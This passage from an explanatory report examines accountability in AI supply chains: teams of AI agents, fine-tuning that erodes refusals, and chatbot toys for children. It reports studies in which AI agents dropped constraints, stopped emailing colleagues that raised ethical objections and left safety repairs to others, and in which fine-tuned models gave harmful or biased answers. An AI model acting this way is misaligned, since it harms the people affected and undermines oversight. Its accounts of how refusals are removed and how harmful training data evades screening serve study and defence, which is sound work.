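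A later study suggests that at least part of this pattern also appears in supply chains for large language models. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people at ten organizations that develop, deploy or use these models. In their preliminary findings, upstream companies trusted their customers to use a model properly and perhaps add safeguards, while downstream companies trusted the parts they received to work. Such trust is normal in business, but it becomes dangerous if each side relies on a check that the other has not made.

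### Faults beyond the accountability horizon

Even a conscientious company may lack the information it needs to assess risks. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a company can usually see only one or two steps along the supply chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was trained and how it is used, and even direct partners each know only part of this. In many cases, therefore, no company can assess the risks reliably.

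Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. Suppose such software often fails to recognize students with dark skin. A university notices because the same students keep asking for help at the start of exams. The software company can reproduce the fault with test photographs, but the cause might be the students' webcams, the way its own program crops the picture, the score it requires for a match, or the photographs used to train the model. It can adjust the cropping and the score, but it can't inspect the training data, which a contractor in another country may have labeled. By elimination it may suspect the model, but it can't prove the model is at fault or repair it, and a supplier with thousands of customers may not hurry to investigate for one of them.

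This is a conceptual argument, although Deng and colleagues' review mistakenly describes it as drawn from interviews. Recent evidence on AI agents fits it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, found that developers often control only some of an agent's parts and processes, and that most agents lacked safety evaluations. OpenAI is in a better position with its ChatGPT Agent because it controls both the model and the surrounding software and can see how the agent is deployed.

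Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains are not modular enough for people to isolate and correct a failure. Widder and Nafus, by contrast, blame too much modularity. Both can be right, because companies divide the work as if the parts were separate, while faults spread easily from one part to the next.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways for companies to see more of the supply chain, such as tracking data as it moves between companies or requiring AI providers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must. They expect customer checks to let a provider see only one or two steps further along the chain.

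### The same job for one agent and for a team

Engineers at the top of a chain differ from those at the bottom in many ways, so interviews cannot isolate the effect of dividing the work. Experiments with AI agents come closer to isolating it, because researchers can give the same job to one agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with individual agents, mainly using Anthropic's Claude models. The teams achieved more for the business but behaved less ethically. After a manager agent split up a job, the other agents tended to drop any constraint that their own instructions did not repeat. In simulated consulting firms, agents stopped emailing fellow agents that raised ethical objections.

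Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause and for remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget allowed for treating only 14 patients, so the agents could not meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

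Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager agent split it among eight coder agents. The coders shared a folder but, in the basic version, could not message each other. In another task, agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. False articles tended to attract more views. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times.

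| Claude model | Sepsis: points by which the team scored lower | News: points by which the team scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who has tested a single agent therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave.

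The third set of tasks was ten consulting proposals, on subjects ranging from waste management at a car plant to getting around sanctions. Another model graded the proposals for ethics. Teams running on Opus 4.1 clearly did worse than a single agent, and teams on Opus 4.7 did worse in some cases. The gaps for the other models were smaller.

### Measuring diffusion of responsibility

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. For the sepsis task, Sonnet marked whether an agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that the program missed too many patients, and tried to fix this. It also marked whether the agent had left the repair to someone else or argued that none was needed. Sonnet had to support each mark with a quotation from the transcript. It had the final score of each run, which might have influenced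 its reading, though its instructions warned against this.

Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the whole program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviors account for about 84% of the gap. This is a statistical association, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviors.

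The explanation works less well for the news task, where the same adjustment narrowed the gap only from 12 points to 10. Teams noticed harm in 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. Diffused responsibility probably explains much of the sepsis result, but something else must have mattered more in the news task.

### Which remedies worked

Several sensible remedies did not reliably help. A group chat narrowed the sepsis gap for two models but not in general. Having coders review one another's work did not close it, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either.

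In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This raised the sepsis score 32 points above the basic team's, which was enough to beat a single agent. On the news task, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between the basic team and a single agent. Naming a lead without the document added 26 points on sepsis but almost nothing on news. The document alone added 15 points on sepsis and 5 on news. It did not lead to more testing, and the researchers infer that it made agents more cautious within their own parts of the system.

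In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to make a team do better than the single agent, and adding the document helped further. Dennis Thompson proposed something similar for human organizations.

### How far a team of agents resembles a supply chain

The agents resemble the engineers most closely in how their work was divided. A coder agent that finishes its own part and never runs the whole program is in much the same position as the engineer with the translation demo. In other respects the agents had an easier task than companies do, because they ran on the same model, worked toward the same goals and could open one another's files. They still missed failures that any of them could have found, which suggests that more disclosure between companies would not be enough if nobody had the job of looking for failures.

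Unlike companies, agents have no contracts, liability or competing profits, and it is hard to know which way this biases the comparison. A company that fears a lawsuit may test more carefully than an agent would, but it may also keep quiet about a fault to protect a sale. We therefore can't use the size of the gap in these experiments to estimate the size of any gap between companies. The gap may also not appear in all models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude, and Shen and colleagues found no similar gap in the two GPT models they tried, although one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

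Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to the situation of separate companies by giving each agent a different user to serve. They measured the group's overall performance, which is only partly a matter of safety. In one test, agents for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one agent serving everyone achieved 64%. In another, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and facts about a patient sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where this happened and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

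The safety lead is the hardest remedy to transfer to companies. The manager agent could let one coder change any file, but nobody in an airline chatbot's supply chain can grant such a right over the whole product. Netomi, for example, cannot retrain OpenAI's model, and OpenAI cannot rewrite the airline's refund policy. But in the shared-budget test, Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results of Claude teams of every size, even when the lead could only give advice. Separate companies could agree to appoint such an adviser if each would let it see enough of its work.

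## Fine-tuning a model that was safe when it was shipped

The agents in those experiments ran on unmodified models. In a real supply chain, a company that buys a model can also fine-tune it after the maker has finished its safety tests. Evidence since 2023 suggests that this fine-tuning often weakens the model's safety, even if the model behaved safely when it was delivered.

Model makers usually add refusals late. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which explains how to commit fraud or make weapons. The maker then trains it to decline requests for such help. The knowledge stays in the model, and the later training changes what the model does with it. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters again. In the usual method, a program changes the parameters *θ* to make this quantity as small as possible:

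*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *θ*)

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *N* example requests, *y*ᵢ is the answer the company wants, and *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. Each training step makes those answers a little more likely. The formula has no term for refusals, so if a change improves the tone of a bank's letters but also makes the model more likely to help with fraud, the formula measures only the improvement in tone.

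### Harmless examples and insecure code

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can make a safe model less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its hosted service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%. For the Llama model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped, but the best mixture still left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.7%.

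*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger effect, which Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This problem differed from the one Qi and colleagues had found, because insecure code is not harmless data. But in both cases, someone who tested only the behavior the training targeted would have missed the damage.

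Researchers have since looked for ways to predict or avoid the broad effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule for one narrow task and found none that taught the task equally well and led to clearly better behavior elsewhere. They could also partly predict which test questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. If that holds up, model makers might be able to warn buyers about weak spots in advance.

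### Why refusals are so easily lost

Fine-tuning a model on as few as 100 harmless examples can make it much less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. General knowledge suffered much less, with the Llama model's score on a standard exam falling from 68.6% to 55.0%. European guidance uses a computing threshold to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a model maker's duties, but training on 100 examples takes hardly any computing power.

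To see what had gone wrong, Guo and colleagues looked at the first word of the answer. At each layer of the model, they compared the scores of words that typically begin a refusal with the scores of words that begin a helpful reply:

margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

In a version of Llama with extra safety training, the refusal score was higher than the compliance score by the last layers, so the model refused. Fine-tuning did not erase the signal for refusing, since the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score now rose higher.

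The speed of recovery supports this account. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Making each answer begin with words like "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Guo and colleagues also copied the state of the final layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the margin. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because very little happens in a model after its final layer, so copying that layer's state practically copies the answer. Their main experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they consider it an open question whether much larger models are as fragile.

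*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several rival explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the parameters. Some fine-tuning examples may conflict with it more than others. Guo and colleagues tested this last idea by fine-tuning the Llama model on the 100 examples that conflicted with safety the least. It still gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a random 100, so careful choice of data reduces the damage without preventing it.

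Fine-tuning does less harm when it teaches the model little that is new, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada. A small Llama model trained on its own answers to ordinary questions ended up far less harmful than the same model trained on answers that people had written. This is little help to a buyer, who fine-tunes a model because its own answers aren't good enough.

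The training method also matters. LoRA, which needs less computing power, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. With LoRA, Guo and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time after training on 100 examples, less often than before fine-tuning, but 44.8% of the time after 5,000. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why damage might start slowly. The first training steps may avoid the parameters that matter for safety, but the shape of the problem gradually steers later steps toward them. Under certain conditions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. The LoRA results don't test that formula, but they show that a reassuring early test can be misleading.

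### What happened to models that people shared

In most of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead measured models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It tested 14 small models, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family, counting the original model in each. The 15 test sets contained 12,538 prompts and covered harmful requests, cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability.

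On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the original Llama model scored 55.8 and its fine-tuned versions averaged 50.9. The original Qwen model scored 64.0 and its fine-tuned versions averaged 64.7. But the fine-tuned Qwen models refused many more harmless requests, which lowered their average score for accepting such requests by 20 points. These refusals are also a fault for a bank's customers, though most safety tests wouldn't detect them.

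Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. One Llama model, fine-tuned on a dataset about content safety, lost 14.2 points, while another, whose creator had deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9. Among the Qwen models, one for programming lost 13.5 points and one for calling software tools gained 18.5. The Llama average also includes Meta's version from before its training as an assistant, which was not fine-tuned in the usual sense and scored 17.5 points below the original. Without it, the average Llama loss falls to 3.1 points.

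Han and Takahashi started with 2,688 models derived from four small ones, kept those whose documentation mentioned training or safety, and then selected a varied group by hand, including some deliberately unsafe models. They acknowledge that this sample is not random and warn that their averages do not estimate the rate of damage among public models in general. Developers who document their models well may also be more careful, which would make the losses look too small, while the deliberately unsafe models may make them look too large.

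The scoring was also rough. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was harmful, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Every test gave the model a general instruction to refuse unsafe requests, so a company that leaves it out could see different results.

Buyers could learn little about a model's safety from its documentation. An automated reader found explicit safety information for only 147 of the 2,688 models, and Han and Takahashi concluded that this information was a poor guide to how a model would behave.

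Experiments under more controlled conditions found larger losses. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on four models fine-tuned on up to five kinds of harmless data. Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Training on mathematics lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, and training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. With programming data, the drop was 0.3 points for one model and 64.5 for another. Each result comes from a single training run by employees of the company that publishes the SafeTune software, but the differences are too large to put down to chance alone.

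Whether medical fine-tuning makes a model more or less safe depends on the training and the test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, gave unsafe responses 61.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original. Another medical version reached only 4.8%. Yet in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was the one medical model that consistently became safer, while three others became less safe. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical, and their questions differed. A hospital that had read only the second study could have chosen the model that did worst in the first.

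The losses also extend beyond refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically trained version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six measures, including fair treatment of different patient groups and handling of contradictory information. Larger models are not necessarily more robust. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, medical training lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.40 to 4.85.

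### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

A company can fine-tune a model in two main ways. It can upload examples to a hosted service, which trains and runs the model, or download an open-weight model and train it on its own computers. The choice determines who can notice a loss of safety.

| | Hosted fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the training data? | The customer, and the host if it screens uploads | The company that fine-tunes, unless it shares the data |
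| Who can retest the result? | The host and the customer, though the customer can usually only send requests and read answers | Anyone with a copy of the new model, which often excludes the original maker |
| Who can withdraw it? | The host can switch it off; the customer can stop using it | The company that fine-tuned it can stop using it, but nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded |
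| Who learns of a failure? | The customer, from complaints; the host, if its monitoring picks it up | The company that runs it, from complaints; the maker only if someone reports it |

A host that sees the data can screen it, but screening is a weak check. In 2023, Qi and colleagues uploaded 100 explicitly harmful examples to OpenAI's service, and its moderation flagged none of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, classified all 100 as harmful, so a better filter was already possible. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and the service may be much stricter now. Even a filter that caught every harmful example would let through the harmless data that caused the losses described above.

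Some training data can pass on bad behavior even though a reader would find nothing wrong with it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers. Other models trained on these sequences could still become misaligned, even though numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had been removed first. A company that uses one AI model to write training examples for another therefore can't judge the second model's safety by reading the examples.

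The host's main advantage is that it can test every fine-tuned model before switching it on. Qi and colleagues recommended such an audit, and suggested that hosts could add compulsory safety examples to each customer's data. The host can also repeat the tests whenever it learns of a new weakness. But it knows little about the customer's business, and to screen the data it has to inspect material that the customer may want to keep private. If a bank negotiates strict privacy for its letters, it makes it harder for the host to help keep the model safe.

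With an open-weight model, nearly all of this falls to the company that does the fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues consider that company the best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the fault is in its version, not the one the maker released. It has the new model, the original to compare it with and the training data. A business that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model may not have access to the training data or the method. According to Fraser and colleagues, most well-meaning developers probably don't know that their model has become less safe.

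### A bank and its customer letters

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 5,000 old replies to customers, after removing names and account numbers. The replies explain fees, apologize for delays and confirm changes of address. None contains anything harmful, but they include almost no refusals, because staff who suspected fraud telephoned the fraud team instead of writing back. The fine-tuned model drafts excellent replies, so the bank puts it in a chatbot that also answers questions about loans. A customer asks how to make a temporary job look permanent on a mortgage application, and the chatbot explains how to do it.

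Seth and colleagues describe a similar case. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make an assistant that assesses credit risk. The quality score of its decisions rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. A bank could easily have approved the assistant based on those figures. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

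The fair-lending percentages are all consistent with a test of just 24 prompts. If the test was that small, refusals fell from two to none, which could be chance, while biased answers rose from 16 to 23, which is harder to attribute to chance. The original model had passed most general safety tests, yet it gave biased reasons in two-thirds of its answers before anyone fine-tuned it. The bank would have inherited this problem from the model's maker and made it worse.

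To catch a regression like this in a hosted model, each party would have to run different tests:

- The model's maker would fine-tune its own model on several kinds of harmless business data and measure how its behavior changes. It would give buyers the test questions and the original model's scores. It may leave later tests to the bank, because only the bank knows what it will train on.
- The host would put the same harmful requests to the original and the fine-tuned model before switching the new one on, along with harmless requests that merely sound alarming. It may assume that the maker has covered general safety and that a regulated bank has covered everything else.
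- The bank's engineers would compare the two models on fraud, unfair lending, requests about other people's accounts and messages from customers in distress. They would repeat this after every round of training. They may think the maker's published safety results still apply, or that the host would have rejected a dangerous model.
- The bank's compliance staff would test the finished chatbot, with its instructions, account data and filters in place. They may take the engineers' report of better letters as a report on the whole model.

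If the bank uses an open-weight model, there may be no host, and the bank has to do the host's tests as well.

A useful comparison takes more questions than people might expect. Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to 2% of fraud questions and the fine-tuned one to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs roughly this many questions for each model:

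*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

That comes to about 370 questions, and the bank needs a similar number for each kind of risk. Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number somewhat. With only 24 questions, the bank would expect, on average, about 0.5 unsafe answers from the original model and 1.5 from the new one, and would learn almost nothing.

The bank also has to test the exact model it plans to use. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 versions of two small models and found that safety could vary with the random seed, the number that determines the order of examples and other chance details. In the most extreme case, two versions that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. If the bank retrains its model every month with the same method, it can't rely on last month's test results.

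A large organization can run tests on this scale. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two chatbots before their public release. The agency used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, without examining the chatbots' inner workings. The tests revealed risks in time for the developers to address them. However, Goh and colleagues warn that such tests could shift the burden away from the companies that make the models. A small credit union probably couldn't write 1,600 prompts about its own business, let alone check the answers.

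### Whether tests and repairs can restore a clean interface

A model maker could reply that this is ordinary maintenance. If a buyer can measure the loss of safety and repair it with little effort, the model maker's safety work can still carry over to the buyer's product, with one added step. The evidence on refusals supports this. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to undo the effect of fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and 50 to undo the effect of 5,000. In Seth and colleagues' worst case, fine-tuning on programming data cut a model's refusal rate from 78% to 14%. A quick edit of its parameters raised the rate to 68%, and further training against harmful answers raised it to 99%.

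Han and Takahashi's repair could also suit a supply chain. They compared the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, turned the difference into a small patch, and added it to every model in the family. They didn't need to know how anyone had trained those models. The patch raised the Llama family's average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. A maker could supply such a patch with each model it releases, but if the patch were published, someone could reverse it to weaken refusals.

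Repairs have side effects that a single safety score can miss. The patch lowered the overall average of three of the eight Llama models. In a family of 27-billion-parameter models, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6. One repair that Seth and colleagues tried reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero. In the credit-risk case, repair brought general refusals to 93.5%, above their original level, so a bank that tested only those would have declared the model fully repaired. But 91.7% of the fair-lending answers still contained biased reasons. An additional adjustment while the model was running lowered this to 83.3%, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning.

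Some faults also appear only in conversations that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code. They also trained a model on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behavior. This worked much better than the mixture, but the code-like format still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

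These experiments used deliberately bad data, and Dubiński and colleagues describe them as small and artificial. A bank's letters are much milder. But if some of its old letters misled customers about overdraft fees, the resulting fault might appear mainly in conversations about fees, which a general safety test would probably not include.

Who can repair the model also depends on how the company obtained it. The quick patches require access to the model's parameters, which customers of a hosted service usually don't have. Repairs that change the training require the original training data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. A bank that uses a hosted service could therefore find a fault that only the host can fix, while the host has no test that would reveal it.

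Maintenance can work, but it does not give the buyer a part whose important properties both sides can specify, verify and predict. The bank has to specify fair lending for its own products, verify it again after every round of training, and accept that nobody can predict the result from the letters. This is much easier if the maker supplies its test questions, the original scores and a tested repair. The contract would also have to name the company that compares the old and new models before each release, and let that company delay the release if the new model is worse.

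## Chatbot toys built on models not meant for children

Even without changing a model, a toy company can cause trouble by using it in a product for people the model's maker did not have in mind. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, but in 2025 anyone could order a $99 teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for the latest edition they worked on, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test. The others were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket that the company Curio markets for ages 3 to 12; and Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10.

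The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex and violence, in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge mature topics or send the user to an adult. Kumma performed worst. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and in long conversations it explained sexual fetishes and brought up explicit ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, and the toys' answers varied between attempts, so the tests show possible failures without measuring how often they would occur.

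Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website. The sexual conversations took place with GPT-4o. The step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral, so OpenAI presumably had no way to see or stop them. The models behind the other two toys were harder to identify. Curio's fine print listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's data but did not specify a model, and neither did Miko 3's packaging or product page.

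### The bear that came back

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy pulled all its toys from sale and promised a safety audit. The audit took a week, and FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

It is less clear whether OpenAI also restored FoloToy's access. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's website, but neither company would confirm that the suspension was over. Gizmodo found that the site described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o". eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that a journalist for the news agency AFP found the bear described there as now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by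 the Chinese company ByteDance.

In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or may have opened a new account under another name. OpenAI's statement is the best evidence available, and if it is true, the bear came back without OpenAI's permission or models.

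Kumma had improved by December 2025, when PIRG reported that the bear no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. When PIRG tested it again for its 2026 report, this time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had changed its safeguards and apparently its model too, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped. But if FoloToy could fix the worst faults within weeks, it could probably have fixed them before selling the bear.

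OpenAI acted quickly after PIRG published its findings, but it had limited power over the toy because FoloToy had built the bear to work with several companies' models. This modular design lets a buyer replace a bad supplier, but it also lets a careless toy maker avoid a supplier's strict rules by switching to another model.

### One rule for users and another for developers

PIRG's next study, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* (March 2026), looked at how toy makers get access to these models. It found more than 20 toys sold online that were advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC News report. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models, so the number of toys that actually use these models may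 be lower.

The researchers also signed up as developers. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. They were still able to make a chatbot that acted as a children's teddy bear on Anthropic's platform, as well as on OpenAI's and Google's, in less than 15 minutes each.

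The companies' rules for the public are much stricter than their checks on developers:

| Company | Rule for people who use its chatbot | Rule for developers | Did it ask about use by minors at sign-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 and up | Must "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content | No |
| Google | Over 13 | No use in services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them | No |
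| Anthropic | Over 18 | Must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI | Yes |
| xAI | No under-13s | Business terms lack the age limit in the consumer terms | No |

OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it lets toy companies build products for young children with them. These positions are consistent only if the toy company, rather than the child, counts as the user. The contract then makes the toy company responsible for protecting the child, and the company must promise to make the product safe.

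Google's terms leave no such opening. If the five toys used Gemini, their makers were breaking those terms, but a ban does little if Google does not ask what its customers are making. Anthropic makes organizations agree to extra guidelines on products for minors, but NBC News found that developers who registered as "individuals" never saw them, so a one-person toy business could miss the rules most relevant to it.

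In reply to the March study, OpenAI said that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer and that it acts against those who break them. It also said that it runs classifiers, programs that automatically sort text, to detect harm to minors. It had earlier told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toy companies were required to use these tools or whether they did use them. Anthropic said that young people are at higher risk of bad outcomes from chatbots and that developers must follow its acceptable use policy. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC News.

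Automated checks can miss content that is harmful to children because the words alone may not reveal the listener's age. A chatbot's explanation of a sexual fetish may be acceptable when the listener is an adult but is harmful when the listener is five. If the model's maker knows that an account belongs to a toy company, it can apply stricter limits to everything the account sends. R.J. Cross, who worked on both PIRG studies, told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. Some developers would lie, but the honest ones would be easy to supervise, and lying would give the company a clear reason to cut them off.

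### Who tests the finished toy

Before buying a toy, parents can learn little about how it was tested. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, complained in a letter to toy makers that companies do not say enough about which models they use, how they tested their products or what safeguards they added. In Fairplay's announcement of the letter, Cross said the companies could easily have spotted many of the faults PIRG found if they had looked harder.

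Somebody has to test the finished toy, because tests of the model alone can't predict how the toy will behave. Curio also listed OpenAI among its suppliers, but its rocket, unlike Kumma, stayed within its limits in long conversations. The difference may lie in the models, the instructions or the filters, and only a test of the whole toy covers all three.

The length of the test matters too. If a toy gives an unsafe answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in *n* exchanges is

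1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.5%, a tester who asks five questions has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a problem, while a child who talks to the toy for 100 exchanges has a 39% chance. This assumes that *p* stays the same throughout a conversation, which is too optimistic. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

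A toy maker that had taken this seriously could have limited how much of a conversation its toy remembers. Miko 3 usually forgot each exchange before the next, and even in its chat mode it remembered only a few. Murray and colleagues noted that this might make the robot less engaging but left fewer ways for inappropriate topics to come up. A company that limits a toy's memory for safety may therefore sell fewer toys.

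The worry that Goh and colleagues raised about application testing applies to these toys. Safeguards that wear off in long conversations are a fault in the model, and every toy that uses the model has it too. If the model's maker can rely on its customers to test for the fault, it has less reason to fix it, and dozens of small companies have to find their own remedy, which some will do badly. Alilo, which sells a talking bunny for children as young as 3, promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG tested it in 2025. A year later the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. Cross accuses AI companies of "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

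A model maker such as OpenAI could hardly hold hour-long conversations with every AI toy, since China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies. But it could test its own models in long conversations with simulated children and give toy makers the results before they choose a model. The toy makers would still have to test their own instructions and filters.

Outside groups have tested some of these toys. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested Miko 3 and two other toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". Miko 3 had done fairly well in PIRG's tests of inappropriate content, but Common Sense Media also considered privacy and emotional attachment. Parents may hear of only one of these results.

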